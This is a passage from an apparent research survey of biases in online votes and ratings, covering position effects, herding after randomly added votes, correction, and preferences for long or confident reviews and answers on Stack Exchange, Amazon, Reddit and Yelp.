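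Burghardt and colleagues also ran a controlled test, which suggests that position affects how people judge answers as well as whether they see them. They asked 270 Mechanical Turk workers to choose the most correct answer to questions from a Stack Exchange forum for learners of English. The answers appeared in random order without scores. When there were eight answers, workers favoured those near the top, even though they moved the mouse over the lower answers about as often and so had apparently looked at them too. This suggests that the formula above is not quite right to assume that a text's appeal is the same wherever it appears.

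When there were only two answers, workers favoured the second, and the researchers could not explain why. People comparing an assistant's answers also see two side by side, so even the direction of position bias in long lists may be a poor guide to its direction in preference pairs.

Another 228 workers saw made-up scores beside the answers, with the highest score first. With two answers, each position received almost exactly the same share of choices as on Stack Exchange's non-technical sites. Real voters therefore behaved much like people shown an arbitrary ranking. Quality may still have influenced votes on the real sites, because similar patterns can have different causes. With eight answers, real voters favoured the top one more strongly than the workers did, perhaps because the top answer on the real sites was often the best.

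### Separating position from early votes

Unless two answers are tied, the one in the higher position usually also has the higher score, so a voter who picks it may be responding to its position, its score or its quality. An ordinary regression, which measures how closely later votes follow early votes and position, cannot separate these influences. Because a good answer gets more votes both early and later, the regression will count some of the effect of quality as an effect of early votes.

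Dev and colleagues tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which affect the outcome only through the suspected cause. For example, economists have estimated how education affects earnings by using the distance from a person's home to the nearest college. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend, but should not affect their pay for any other reason.

For votes on Stack Exchange, the researchers used two instruments, both to do with timing: how long after the question an answer appeared, and whether it was the first, second or a later answer. An early answer has more time to collect its first votes. Dev and colleagues argue that timing should have little further effect once those votes are in. They applied the method to three sites, which deal with English usage, mathematics and computer problems (Super User), in four steps:

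1. For each question, they found the moment when its answers had received 5% of all the votes they would ever get. They repeated the analysis with later cut-offs, up to 30%.
2. They recorded each answer's score and position at that moment, and the net votes it received afterwards.
3. They predicted the early score and position from the two timing variables, with an allowance for the author's reputation. The predictions leave out differences in early votes that come from the quality of the answer, provided that timing is unrelated to quality.
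4. They estimated how far the predicted score and position, rather than the actual ones, explained the later votes.

The table gives their estimates for the 5% cut-off. Votes and positions are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between the two methods.

| Site | Early votes, ordinary regression | Early votes, instruments | Position, ordinary regression | Position, instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
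| English | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Super User | 1.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

Ordinary regression overstated the effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of position by a factor of up to 1.9, although on the mathematics site the two methods gave almost the same answer. The two errors are probably linked, because early votes and position are correlated, and a method that gives too much weight to one will tend to give too little to the other.

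Dev and colleagues number positions from 1 at the top, yet their estimates for position are positive. Taken literally, this would mean that answers lower on the page gained more votes. They presumably reversed the scale before fitting the model, since they interpret the result as an advantage for answers higher on the page.

The effects were smaller with later cut-offs, and the researchers conclude that the first few votes matter most. But the effects may have shrunk partly because a later cut-off leaves fewer votes still to come.

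Dev and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on assumptions nobody can test with these data. Fast answers may come from experts, and an author's reputation is only a rough measure of expertise. A late answer may repeat what an earlier one said, or improve on it. In either case, timing affects later votes through the content of the answer, and the estimates for early votes and position will include some of that effect.

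A more basic problem is that the method may not fully separate the effects of early votes and position. Stack Exchange sets position largely by score, and both instruments measure how early an answer arrived, so the method has to tell the two effects apart using small differences between, say, being the second answer and being an hour late. With only two instruments for two effects, there is also no spare one to check the results against. The general conclusion that position has a sizeable effect of its own fits the evidence from tied answers, but the exact split between position and early votes is much less certain.

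*Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) uses a model to separate the quality of each answer from the effects of rank and earlier votes. It then calculates how likely the same answer would be to get a positive vote at a different rank, or with equal numbers of earlier upvotes and downvotes. This method does not need an instrumental variable, but its results depend on how well the model estimates quality.

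Dev and colleagues found that badges sway voters more than the reputation score does. To estimate the effect of badges, they used a different instrument, the popularity of the questions an author had answered in the past. Answering a popular question brings in more votes, and so more badges, without making the author's next answer any better. They decided against using the number of past answers because people may improve with practice. They found that gold badges had two to three times the effect of silver or bronze ones. Gold badges also had about twice the effect on the English site as on the mathematics site, perhaps because it is harder to say which answer about English usage is right.

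### Does posting early also raise the ratio?

Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, found that a product's later reviews tended to have fewer votes and lower helpfulness ratios than its earlier ones. If early posting only brought a review more readers, it would raise the number of votes but not the helpfulness ratio. The study covered 238,809 reviews of 27,574 products at four large online retailers. Some customers had written a review on the retailer's website unprompted, and others had responded to an email.

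Their estimates imply that a product's first review, if written on the website, would get about 1.8 votes and the twentieth about 1.0. The helpfulness ratio would fall from about 84% to 79%. For reviews written in response to an email, votes would fall from about 1.2 to 0.6 and the ratio from 83% to 80%. In other words, the twentieth review gets little more than half as many votes as the first, but its ratio is only three to five percentage points lower. (The estimates assume a steady decline, which cannot continue for long, since the number of votes would drop below zero after about 45 reviews.)

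Askalidis and Malthouse attribute the falling ratio to the retailers' default sort order, which puts reviews with the highest ratio first, so that reviews readers already consider helpful get more readers and more positive votes. This explains the number of votes better than it explains the ratio, because extra readers bring unhelpful votes as well as helpful ones. In the example of the two equally good reviews, the ratio stayed at 80%. For the sort order to raise the ratio, a high position or a good displayed score would normally also have to make readers judge the review more favourably.

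Late reviews could also lose votes through bad luck. If the first person to vote on a late review marks it unhelpful, the review drops below many others and may never get the readers who would correct its score. An early review has fewer rivals, so an unlucky first vote does less harm.

*First-Mover Advantage in Online Review Platform* (Jin, Animesh and Pinsonneault, 2015) tested whether early reviews have an advantage, using 4,811 Amazon reviews of 80 books. Unlike Liu and colleagues' study, it controlled for how long each review had been online, as well as its length, its star rating and the reviewer's record. Earlier reviews still had higher helpfulness ratios, and the first ten reviews of a book had the highest. So the advantage does not come only from having more time to collect votes.

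The effect is small. If their estimate applies to each place in the order of arrival, a review posted a hundred places later would have a ratio of about 77% instead of 80%. They describe the work as research in progress and the results as preliminary. They also expected frequent reviewers, who may be seeking a reputation, to take advantage of this effect by posting early, but found no significant sign of it.

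Later reviews may have lower ratios because they add less to what readers already know. The first review to warn that a camera drains its battery is useful to a shopper, but the fifth adds almost nothing, and a reader could honestly call it unhelpful even if it is just as accurate and well written. Jin and colleagues argue similarly that early reviews remove more of a shopper's uncertainty and that later reviewers have to find something different to say. If this explanation is right, the lower ratio accurately reflects that later reviews add less, but it still doesn't measure the quality of the text alone.

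Neither study measured how much later reviews repeated earlier ones, but Askalidis and Malthouse's results hint that repetition does not fully explain the falling ratio. The ratio fell only about half as fast for reviews written in response to an email as for those written on the website. We might expect the email reviewers to repeat earlier reviews more often, because they wrote on a page that showed no other reviews, while website reviewers could see information about the existing ones. However, the two groups also differed in other ways. For example, website reviewers gave lower star ratings as reviews accumulated, and email reviewers did not. Some email reviewers had probably also read the reviews before they bought the product.

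A better test would be to show the same late review to two groups of readers, only one of which has already read the earlier reviews. If repetition is the cause, that group should find the late review less helpful than the other group does. If early reviewers write better reviews, the two groups should find it about equally helpful.

### Reviews that nobody votes on

Studies of the helpfulness ratio have to leave out reviews without votes, and their results will be misleading if those reviews differ from the rest. Kuan, Hui and colleagues (2015) examined this in *What Makes a Review Voted?*, using 37,007 Amazon reviews of DVDs and 89,362 of books, all at least three months old. About 76% of the DVD reviews and 82% of the book reviews had at least one vote. These shares are much higher than in the 2014 Amazon collection, probably because many of the sampled reviews were of popular titles.

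A review was more likely to have a vote if it had been online longer or if the product sold well. It was less likely to have one if the product had many other reviews, as we would expect if readers read only a few. Reviews by people with Amazon's "top reviewer" badge were more likely to receive votes and had higher ratios.

Reviews with unusual star ratings were more likely to receive a vote but had lower expected ratios. A DVD review with an average chance of receiving a vote, 76%, would have a chance of roughly 87% if its rating were one star further from the product's average. The same difference would lower its expected ratio by about 10 percentage points, or by about 7 points for a book review. Yin and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Apple's App Store. Reviews with unusual ratings are therefore overrepresented among the reviews that have a ratio.

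To correct for the missing reviews, Kuan and colleagues first estimated each review's chance of receiving a vote and then included it in their model of the ratio:

expected ratio of a voted review = effect of its known features + ρσλ

Here λ is larger for reviews that were unlikely to receive a vote, and σ measures how much ratios vary for reasons the model does not cover. ρ is the correlation between the unknown factors that attract votes and those that raise the ratio. If ρ is zero, the missing reviews do not bias the estimates.

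The researchers estimated ρ at about 0.68 for DVDs and 0.54 for books. This suggests that reviews without votes would have had lower ratios than similar reviews with votes, so the observed ratios overstate how favourably readers would rate reviews as a whole. It does not show that the reviews without votes were worse, because the model omits a review's place on the page, and a high place could both attract votes and make readers more favourable.

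The correction is also rather fragile. Both parts of the model use the same features, so the correction depends heavily on assumptions about how the unknown factors are distributed. When Kuan and colleagues measured the readability of book reviews differently, the estimate of ρ fell to slightly below zero. The finding about unusual star ratings held in every version of the model.

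## Do people vote the way earlier voters did?

To some extent, people vote the way the displayed votes lean, which is known as herding. In the best-known experiment on the question, a single upvote added at random raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. But readers also vote against a score or rank that seems undeserved, which is known as correction, and a text that gets enough votes often recovers from a misleading start.

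Researchers cannot separate herding from quality using only a site's ordinary records, because a good answer attracts positive votes both early and late. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* measures herding as the ratio of how likely voters are to side with the majority so far to how likely they are to go against it. Herding would produce a high ratio, but so would a very good answer. The instrumental variables that Dev and colleagues used are only a partial solution, because they depend on assumptions that cannot be tested.

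Researchers can separate the effect of an earlier vote from the quality of the text by adding the first vote themselves to texts chosen at random. Those texts are on average as good as the rest, so any later difference in their votes must come from the added vote.

### One random vote

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether earlier votes influence later ones over five months on a news site where members vote on each other's comments. They gave each of 101,281 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. They cannot name the site for legal reasons, but MIT News reported that it works similarly to Reddit.

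The next person to see an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. This increase is relative, so if 5 in 100 readers would normally have upvoted the comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after the added vote. The effect accumulated, so upvoted comments finished with scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high score.

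A comment's position on the page cannot explain the result. Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that the site ordered comments by date, not by score. The added vote therefore changed the number beside a comment without moving the comment.

An added downvote made readers more likely to vote against the comment but also more likely to vote for it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the final scores.

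Herding also varied by topic, appearing under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson asked whether the difference depends on how subjective or emotional a topic is. That doesn't clearly explain why business and economics differed, and with seven topics, some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Changed opinions or more voters?

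An added upvote could raise a comment's score without changing anybody's opinion of it. Suppose that 1,000 people read a comment, 5% of them vote, and 80% of the votes are positive. The comment gets 40 upvotes and 10 downvotes, for a score of 30. If the added upvote only draws attention to the comment, so that 6% of readers vote, it gets 48 upvotes and 12 downvotes, and its score rises by a fifth, to 36. The score would also be 36 if 5% of readers voted but their opinion improved, so that 86% of the votes were positive.

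The added vote might also attract different voters, such as people who upvote almost everything. Muchnik and colleagues could check this because they observed the same users many times and knew whether each had upvoted, downvoted or abstained on comments with and without an added vote. If the added vote only attracted more generous voters, the mix of voters would change, but each group would approve as often as before.

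Taylor concludes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that changed opinion is at least one significant part of the effect of added votes. "Opinion" here means how people voted, and some may have gone along with the score without thinking any better of the comment. There was little evidence that the added votes attracted different types of people, but they did change the share of upvotes within groups of users. Both kinds of added vote also increased turnout.

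Turnout may also explain part of the correction. Most votes on the site were positive, so a downvote that drew attention to a comment would have brought it more upvotes. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who has run experiments on social influence, asked in response to the study whether the positive bias was specific to this site or a general feature of such feedback.

### The same test on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar test on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on the site and gave it an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. In a parallel experiment, they did the same for comments under posts that were quickly becoming popular. The experiments covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

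The asymmetry did not reappear. The table shows the average change in final scores, compared with texts that received no added vote.

| Texts | After an added upvote | After an added downvote |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Reddit posts | 11.02% higher | 5.15% lower |
| Reddit comments | No significant change | 37.4% lower |

The most likely reason for the difference is that Reddit uses scores to order the page. Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for upvoted posts largely to greater visibility. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments under a post by default, so in a long discussion a single downvote could be enough to hide a new comment.

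Readers can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment. On the first site, a downvoted comment kept its place, and anyone who thought the vote unfair could cancel it. On Reddit, many of the people who might have done so probably never saw the comment. The two studies may therefore be consistent about how people react to a displayed score, since the Reddit experiments cannot separate that reaction from the effect of a comment's position.

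The Reddit averages also depend heavily on a few very popular posts and comments. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. An added upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000, while an added downvote made no clear difference at that level. Upvoted and untouched comments had similar average scores, but they did differ in tests that are less sensitive to extreme scores.

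Group sizes are another reason to trust the results for posts more than those for comments. Each comment had an equal chance of an upvote, a downvote or neither, yet the researchers had 35,704 upvoted comments and only 28,952 untouched ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size.

Voters may not notice that earlier votes influence them. Glenski and Weninger cite a survey in which Reddit users said that other people's votes had little influence on their own.

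### Vote counts beside each story

*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014) compared the influence of displayed votes with that of position and content. Hogg and Lerman used the same list of 100 science stories they had used to measure position bias, but now some of the paid participants could see how many earlier participants had recommended each story. The counts were real and started from zero. Hogg and Lerman estimated appeal and visibility from participants who saw no counts, used those estimates to calculate how many votes each story should receive, and compared this with the actual number.

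After this adjustment, stories with displayed counts in the top quarter of the range got about twice as many votes as those in the bottom quarter. By comparison, the most appealing quarter of stories had about three times the appeal of the least appealing quarter, and the most visible positions got about four times the attention of the least visible. Hogg and Lerman conclude that displayed counts matter about half as much as content and position.

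A high displayed count can apparently double a story's votes, but that estimate is rough because high counts were rare. Participants saw a story with a displayed count about 81,000 times, and the count was in the top quarter of the range only 165 of those times.

The counts also made people do less work. Participants who could see them finished about 40 seconds (20%) sooner. Most participants judged stories by the title and summary alone, but about a quarter opened at least one full article. Those who did opened an average of 4.3 articles without counts and 2.5 with them. After opening an article, they recommended it 50% of the time without counts and 66% of the time with them.

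Hogg and Lerman compared the same stories with and without counts. For most stories, people who opened them were more likely to recommend them when counts were displayed, so the rise from 50% to 66% is not explained by people becoming choosier about what they opened. People recommended 75% of the stories they opened if the count was above the median, and 65% if it was below. The researchers conclude that the counts changed people's preferences.

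This comparison holds the story constant but doesn't control for differences between readers. People who open two or three articles instead of four may choose only subjects that interest them, and would then recommend more of what they open even if the counts had no influence. Articles with low counts also did better than articles with no counts, which is odd because copying other voters should have hurt the low-count articles. Herding explains the gap between 65% and 75% more convincingly than it explains the whole rise.

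### Did the recommendations get worse?

Hogg and Lerman tested whether people who read less and copy more make worse recommendations. They measured how closely the number of votes followed each story's appeal, where a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. When the most recently recommended story moved to the top of the list, the correlation was 0.77 without vote counts and 0.79 with them. When the order was fixed, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. Neither change was statistically significant, though the study could easily have missed a modest loss in the fixed order. The order of the stories clearly affected the correlation much more than the counts did.

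Votes did become more unequal. Appealing stories tend to take an early lead, and displaying their vote counts then brings them more attention and approval. The ranking can stay about as accurate while the gaps between scores grow, so a story with three times as many votes as another may be only slightly better.

Following earlier voters is therefore often sensible. They have information that a hurried reader lacks, and in this experiment relying on them gave similar results for less effort. But this works only if enough people still judge for themselves, because a copied vote raises the count without adding any new information about the story.

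### Voting against the ranking

Amazon shoppers appear to have used their votes partly to change the order of reviews. Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims (2014), in *Was this review helpful to you?*, found that a review received more votes when it was ranked higher or lower than it deserved. The votes were more positive if it was ranked too low and more negative if it was ranked too high, which would move it towards its proper place. The researchers conclude that people's votes depend on the context in which they see a review, even though they are asked about that review alone.

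Some of this would happen even if nobody meant to correct the ranking. A mediocre review that reaches the top by luck will then get worse votes than its rank suggests, because it is mediocre. The number of votes is stronger evidence of deliberate correction, because only people who want to fix the order have a special reason to vote on a misplaced review.

The finding also depends on how one measures the rank a review deserves. Estimating it from the review's eventual votes would partly build in the result, because any review that happened to collect a burst of positive votes would end up with a high rank and therefore seem to have started too low.

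Amazon apparently no longer has a negative vote, so shoppers may now be able to correct earlier votes in only one direction. They can still vote up an underrated review but can only ignore an overrated one.

Herding and correction can both occur on the same page, because they depend on how firm the reader's opinion is. Someone with no strong view of a comment may take its score as a hint. Someone who sees a thin review ranked above a thorough one has a clear view and a reason to act on it. This would also fit the asymmetry that Muchnik and colleagues found, since an undeserved upvote on a new comment probably annoys few people, but an undeserved downvote looks unfair to the commenter.

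### Which wins in the long run?

In most experiments on popularity, the better option eventually recovers from an early disadvantage. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), van de Rijt reanalysed earlier studies in which people at first saw information that heavily favoured inferior options. In every study, the better options gained ground. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment long enough for each option's popularity to settle, and the better option ended up more popular in every trial.

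Popularity can correct itself even when it influences everybody. Suppose 40% of people would choose a certain song if they knew nothing about its popularity, but it happens to get 80% of the early choices. Seeing this, 60% of the next listeners choose it. Influence has raised the song's appeal by half, but its share of all choices still falls because 60% is less than 80%, and the influence weakens as the share falls.

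An early lead lasts only if the pull of the majority is strong enough. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) gives the threshold for a simple case with two equally attractive products. Each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. With probability p, the new customer buys what most of the three bought, and otherwise buys the other product. If p is below 5/6, or about 83%, an early lead fades and the products end up with equal shares. If p is higher, one product keeps a majority, with a share of

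(1 + √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1)))/2

When p is 0.9, the leading product ends up with about 85% of the market and the other with 15%. Since the products are equally attractive, early luck can decide which one leads.

Scores can also go wrong permanently under weaker influence. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, analyse a model in which each person sees the average rating so far before giving one. The rating is

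R = λx + (1 − λ)r

where x is the displayed average, r is the rating the person would have given alone, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the person gives way to the average. The model is about ratings on a scale, but a helpfulness ratio is also an average, with each vote counting as 1 or 0.

If people's willingness to give way is unrelated to their opinion, the average eventually reaches the true mean, μ, which is the average of everyone's independent ratings. If people with one opinion give way more than people with another, it settles elsewhere:

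long-run average = μ − Cov(λ, r)/(1 − average λ)

Cov(λ, r) is the covariance, which is positive if people with higher opinions are swayed more by earlier ratings and negative if they are swayed less. Suppose half of all readers would rate a text 1 and half would rate it 0, so the true mean is 0.5. The satisfied readers have a λ of 0.2 and the dissatisfied ones a λ of 0.6. The covariance is then −0.1 and the average λ is 0.4, so the rating settles at 0.5 + 0.1/0.6, or about 0.67, and stays there however many more ratings come in. A site would have this problem if its readers tended to accept undeserved praise and resist undeserved criticism, as readers seem to have done on the site Muchnik and colleagues studied.

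Early raters can even permanently determine the average rating. This requires divided opinions and people who adjust their ratings more the further their opinion is from the average, perhaps because they suspect their own experience was unusual. Suppose the same two halves of readers ignore an average within 0.5 of their own opinion but move 80% of the way towards one that is further off. The average then settles at about 0.17 if the early ratings are low and about 0.83 if they are high.

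Kontalexi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if people are instead swayed less by an average that is far from their own opinion. In that case, only a sustained campaign of fraudulent ratings would do lasting harm, not a few early ones. (The caption to their example of two outcomes describes people of this kind, presumably by mistake, since the proof rules out two outcomes for them.)

Even when a score corrects itself, it may take a very long time. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone has the same λ, an early error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^−(1 − λ), where n is the number of ratings. Going from 10 ratings to 100 reduces the error to a tenth of its size if there is no influence, but only to about a quarter if λ is 0.4. Most reviews get only a handful of votes, so later votes may never outweigh a misleading first one.

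### How large is the effect?

*Biases in online reputation systems* (Sterner, 2026) surveys the evidence on ratings and reviews and treats herding as a correlation between reviewers' errors. In the simplest case, where every pair of errors has the same correlation, ρ, n reviews are only as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.05, 100 reviews are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and no number of reviews is equivalent to more than 20.

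Collecting more reviews can sometimes remove the effect of herding, although Sterner concludes that it cannot. In Kontalexi and colleagues' model, successive ratings are also correlated, but the average still reaches the true mean if raters' tendency to follow earlier ratings is unrelated to their own opinions, because the influence of each early rating fades. Extra reviews don't help when the correlation persists or when raters with one opinion follow earlier ratings more than those with the opposite opinion.

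The influence of earlier reviews also depends on how prominently a site displays them. Sterner describes a study of TripAdvisor by Han and Anderson in which new reviews correlated most strongly with the reviews at the top of the page. The correlation was negligible by the third visible review.

The survey gives no combined estimate of the effect. Its evidence on added votes still comes from the 2013 experiment, and its list of studies on social influence omits the Reddit experiments, which found a different result for downvotes. Together, these experiments suggest that one early upvote raises a text's final score by between 0% and about 25%. An early downvote may have no lasting effect or may lower the score by more than a third, although lost exposure probably explains much of the larger figure.

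Herding therefore seems to influence votes less than position does. On most sites, however, the two effects combine, because an early vote can move a text up the page even if it changes nobody's opinion.

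## Do readers vote for long and confident writing?

Longer reviews and answers tend to get more favourable votes, but the link is weak on average. Most studies cannot separate the effect of length itself from that of the information that usually comes with it. There is less evidence on confident writing, and it is more mixed. Some experiments suggest that readers trust a reviewer who sounds sure, but in a study of 5.9 million reviews, those that expressed doubt did better.

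### How strong is the link with length?

Ocampo Diaz and Ng list ten studies that found a positive correlation between a review's length and its helpfulness, and two that did not. One of the ten is Mudambi and Schuff's 2010 study of Amazon reviews, which later researchers often used as a model. The list does not show how large the correlation is.

Wang, Wang and Yao (2018), in *What makes a helpful online review?*, estimated its size with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They combined 62 estimates of the link between length and helpfulness, with a total sample of about 2.1 million, and found an average correlation of 0.094. To see what this means, pick two reviews at random. If length and helpfulness both follow a bell curve, the chance that the longer review is also the more helpful one is

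1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. For a correlation of 0.094, the chance is about 53%. Hu and Yang (2021), in *What makes online reviews helpful in tourism and hospitality?*, found a higher average of 0.218 for hotels, restaurants and similar services, which gives about 57%. Real review lengths do not follow a bell curve, so both percentages are rough.

The correlations in Wang and colleagues' data vary widely between studies. Their standard deviation is about 0.13, larger than the average correlation, so we should expect no link or a negative one in some studies. The confidence interval the paper gives for the average, 0.093 to 0.096, doesn't account for this variation and makes the result look far more precise than it is.

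Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure helpfulness. In *Understanding the determinants of online review helpfulness*, Hong, Xu and colleagues (2017) also found a positive effect of length and traced the mixed results to differences in the measure, the website and the type of product. Wang and colleagues pooled studies of the helpfulness ratio with studies of the number of helpful votes, but a long review may collect more votes simply because more people notice it.

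However, length is linked to both measures. *Anxious or Angry?* (Yin, Bond and Zhang, 2014) studied reviews of online shops on Yahoo! Shopping. Among the 7,322 reviews with at least one vote, length correlated at 0.18 with the helpfulness ratio. Unhappy customers wrote longer reviews, and readers found low ratings more helpful, but length was still linked to helpfulness after the researchers accounted for the star rating. *Anxious and Angry* (Shaft, Tian and Whang, 2020) examined a similar site, SiteJabber, which has a "helpful" button but no negative one. Its estimates imply that an extra 100 words bring a review roughly 20% more helpful votes.

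Extra words help only up to a point. Wang and colleagues report that *A study of factors that contribute to online review helpfulness* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found a threshold beyond which more words made little or no difference. Other studies in the meta-analysis found that very long reviews were less likely to be helpful. Kuan and colleagues suggested that length attracts readers at first, but puts them off once the effort of reading exceeds what they expect to learn. This pattern may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A site where most reviews are short will show a positive correlation between length and helpfulness, while one with many very long reviews may show none.

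Single studies in this field also warrant some caution. Huang and Yen (2013), in *Predicting the Helpfulness of Online Reviews*, repeated an earlier analysis with similar data and methods but could not reproduce its model. They confirmed only three factors as significant predictors of helpfulness, and their model explained much less of the variation between reviews than the original did.

The evidence that readers favour fluent writing is weaker than the evidence that they favour length. Wang and colleagues found that ease of reading had the strongest link with helpfulness of all the factors they examined, with a correlation of 0.110 from 19 estimates. But Hong and colleagues found no significant effect, and neither did Hu and Yang. Ghose and Ipeirotis found that spelling errors were associated with lower helpfulness, so readers may notice bad writing more than they reward good writing.

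### When does a preference for length count as a bias?

Length bias means preferring a longer text when the extra length adds nothing useful. Suppose one review makes four points about a camera in 60 words, and another makes eight points in 150. A reader has good reason to prefer the longer one. To test for bias, researchers would have to stretch the short review to 150 words without adding a point, then show the two versions to different groups of readers. If readers found the padded version more helpful, length alone would be the cause. Even a tie would be a little surprising, because the padded version takes two and a half times as long to read.

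The correlations above do not meet this test because they compare reviews by different people, and those reviews differ in content as well as length. The studies of Yahoo! Shopping and SiteJabber accounted for star rating and reading difficulty, among other things, but not for how much a shopper could learn from each review.

There is a hint in Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis that the link may disappear when researchers use methods other than regression. The 48 estimates from regression models had an average correlation of 0.06, while the 14 from other methods, which include experiments, averaged −0.05. But the second group is small, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many of its studies held the information fixed. Both averages are also below the overall average of 0.094, so the researchers must have calculated the group averages differently from the overall one, perhaps without giving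 large studies more weight.

Lee, Jin and Mimno (2016), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, came closer to separating length from content. They modelled the sequence of votes on Amazon reviews and on answers from 82 Stack Exchange communities. In their model, the chance that a vote is positive is

1/(1 + exp(−(q + λr + μs + νu)))

Here q is the quality of the text, r and s are the shares of positive and negative votes it has received so far, and u is its length compared with the average answer to the same question. The other symbols measure how strongly voters respond to each of these. ν is positive if voters on a question prefer longer answers and negative if they prefer shorter ones.

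This approach has the advantage that an answer's relative length can change while its text stays the same. A 200-word answer is longer than average next to a 100-word answer, but becomes shorter than average once someone posts a 600-word answer. If voters then rate the 200-word answer less favourably, its content cannot be the reason. However, the new answer might be better and make the old one look worse by comparison. The model also uses differences between answers, so its estimates do not depend only on these changes.

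Including length improved the model's predictions only slightly. A measure of prediction error fell from 0.141 to 0.135 on the English usage site and from 0.150 to 0.142 on the physics site, but stayed at 0.045 on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. Lee and colleagues let the preference for length vary by question because some readers may value brevity, while others may assume a long answer is credible before reading it.

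### Long answers on crowded pages

Readers comparing several answers may notice how much of the page each one fills. In *The myopia of crowds*, Burghardt and colleagues studied votes in 250 Stack Exchange communities. They recorded twelve attributes of each answer just before each vote and used regression to find which ones best predicted the voter's choice.

An answer's place on the page and its "word share" were the strongest predictors. Word share is the answer's fraction of all the words in all the answers to a question. A 200-word answer has a word share of 50% if there is one other answer of the same length, and 10% if there are nine. The author's reputation score, the number of links and the ease of reading made little difference. (The regression did not include badges, which do influence votes.)

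Word share became a stronger predictor as the number of answers rose from two to twenty, except in communities where members discuss how a site is run. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that people faced with many answers pick one that stands out instead of evaluating them all. Another possibility is that later voters, who see more answers, are less careful than early voters.

An answer's position on the page also became a stronger predictor on pages with more answers, but this result depends on how position is measured. The researchers divided each answer's position by the number of answers, so the bottom of the page had the same value whether there were three answers or twenty. Without this step, the effect of moving down one place would have shrunk as the number of answers grew. The growing influence of word share depends less on the choice of measure, because it remained when the researchers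 also included the plain word count.

Word count had a slightly negative effect, and Burghardt and colleagues concluded that voters prefer somewhat shorter answers, if they have a preference at all. This conclusion is doubtful because, if an answer's word share and the number of answers stay the same, its word count can rise only if the other answers are longer too. The effect may therefore reflect pages where all the answers are long, rather than voters' opinion of a long answer.

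Word share does not establish length bias either, because an answer that fills half the page may cover the question more completely than the other answers, and voters may choose it for that reason. Word share also added little to the accuracy of the predictions. When the researchers removed it from the model, the predictions for technical communities were almost as good. On pages with many answers, a model that used only position did nearly as well as the full one.

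The study's evidence from accepted answers is stronger. The person who asked a question can accept one answer, which the site then marks prominently. Burghardt and colleagues compared the votes on accepted answers before and after the mark appeared. Voters already favoured these answers before the mark, presumably because many of them were good. They usually favoured them even more afterwards, and the increase was larger on pages with more answers.

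Accepting an answer does not change its text, so the additional votes cannot be a response to its length, clarity or information. Voters most likely used the acceptance mark as a shortcut. The effect of length can't be isolated this way, because an answer's length and content are both fixed from the start. A voter who chooses a long answer could be responding to either.

Askers do not accept answers at random, so this is not quite an experiment. People who vote after acceptance may differ from those who vote before, and authors can edit their answers in the meantime. Voters may also be sensible to follow the asker, who has often tried the solution and knows that it works.

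However, an answer's place on the page and its word share predicted askers' choices even better than they predicted voters' choices. Voters who follow the accepted mark may therefore be copying someone who relied on shortcuts more than they would have. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that votes may be a better measure of an answer's quality than acceptance, which earlier researchers had often treated as the best one available.

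### Certain and hedged wording

Confidence bias is a response to the writer's tone. A reader has it if "the battery will fail" seems more helpful than "the battery may fail" when both reviewers have the same evidence. Readers who are already sure of an opinion may also favour reviews that match it, but this is agreement bias, which involves the reader's confidence rather than the writer's. Agreement bias may explain what Yin, Mitra and Zhang found in Apple's App Store.

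A confident tone can still be a useful clue that a writer is right, because people who know a subject well often have more reason to be sure. It misleads readers when it has little to do with accuracy.

In *Expressions of doubt and trust in online user reviews*, Evans, Stavrova and Rosenbusch analysed 5.9 million Yelp reviews of local businesses. They used LIWC, a program that calculates what percentage of a text's words appear on preset lists, such as tentative words or words that express certainty. People were more likely to find a review useful if it contained doubtful language. According to the preprint, this remained true when the researchers accounted for the review's length and the complexity of its language.

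A confidence bias would produce the opposite result. But word counts cannot show that readers valued the doubt itself. A reviewer who weighs a restaurant's strengths against its weaknesses will probably use more tentative words than one who only praises it, and readers may have liked the balance. Evans and colleagues also note that earlier studies found mixed results on whether people trust confident advisers more. Advisers who express doubt seem to do best when people suspect a conflict of interest, as they reasonably might with online reviews.

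Expressing doubt can make a review less persuasive. *Excellent Product … But Too Early to Say* found in experiments that people who read a tentative review were less certain of their opinion of the product and less willing to buy it than people who read a positive, negative or mixed review. The effect was weaker when the reader had a lot of experience with the product and when the reviewer seemed to be a novice, perhaps because people expect novices to be unsure.

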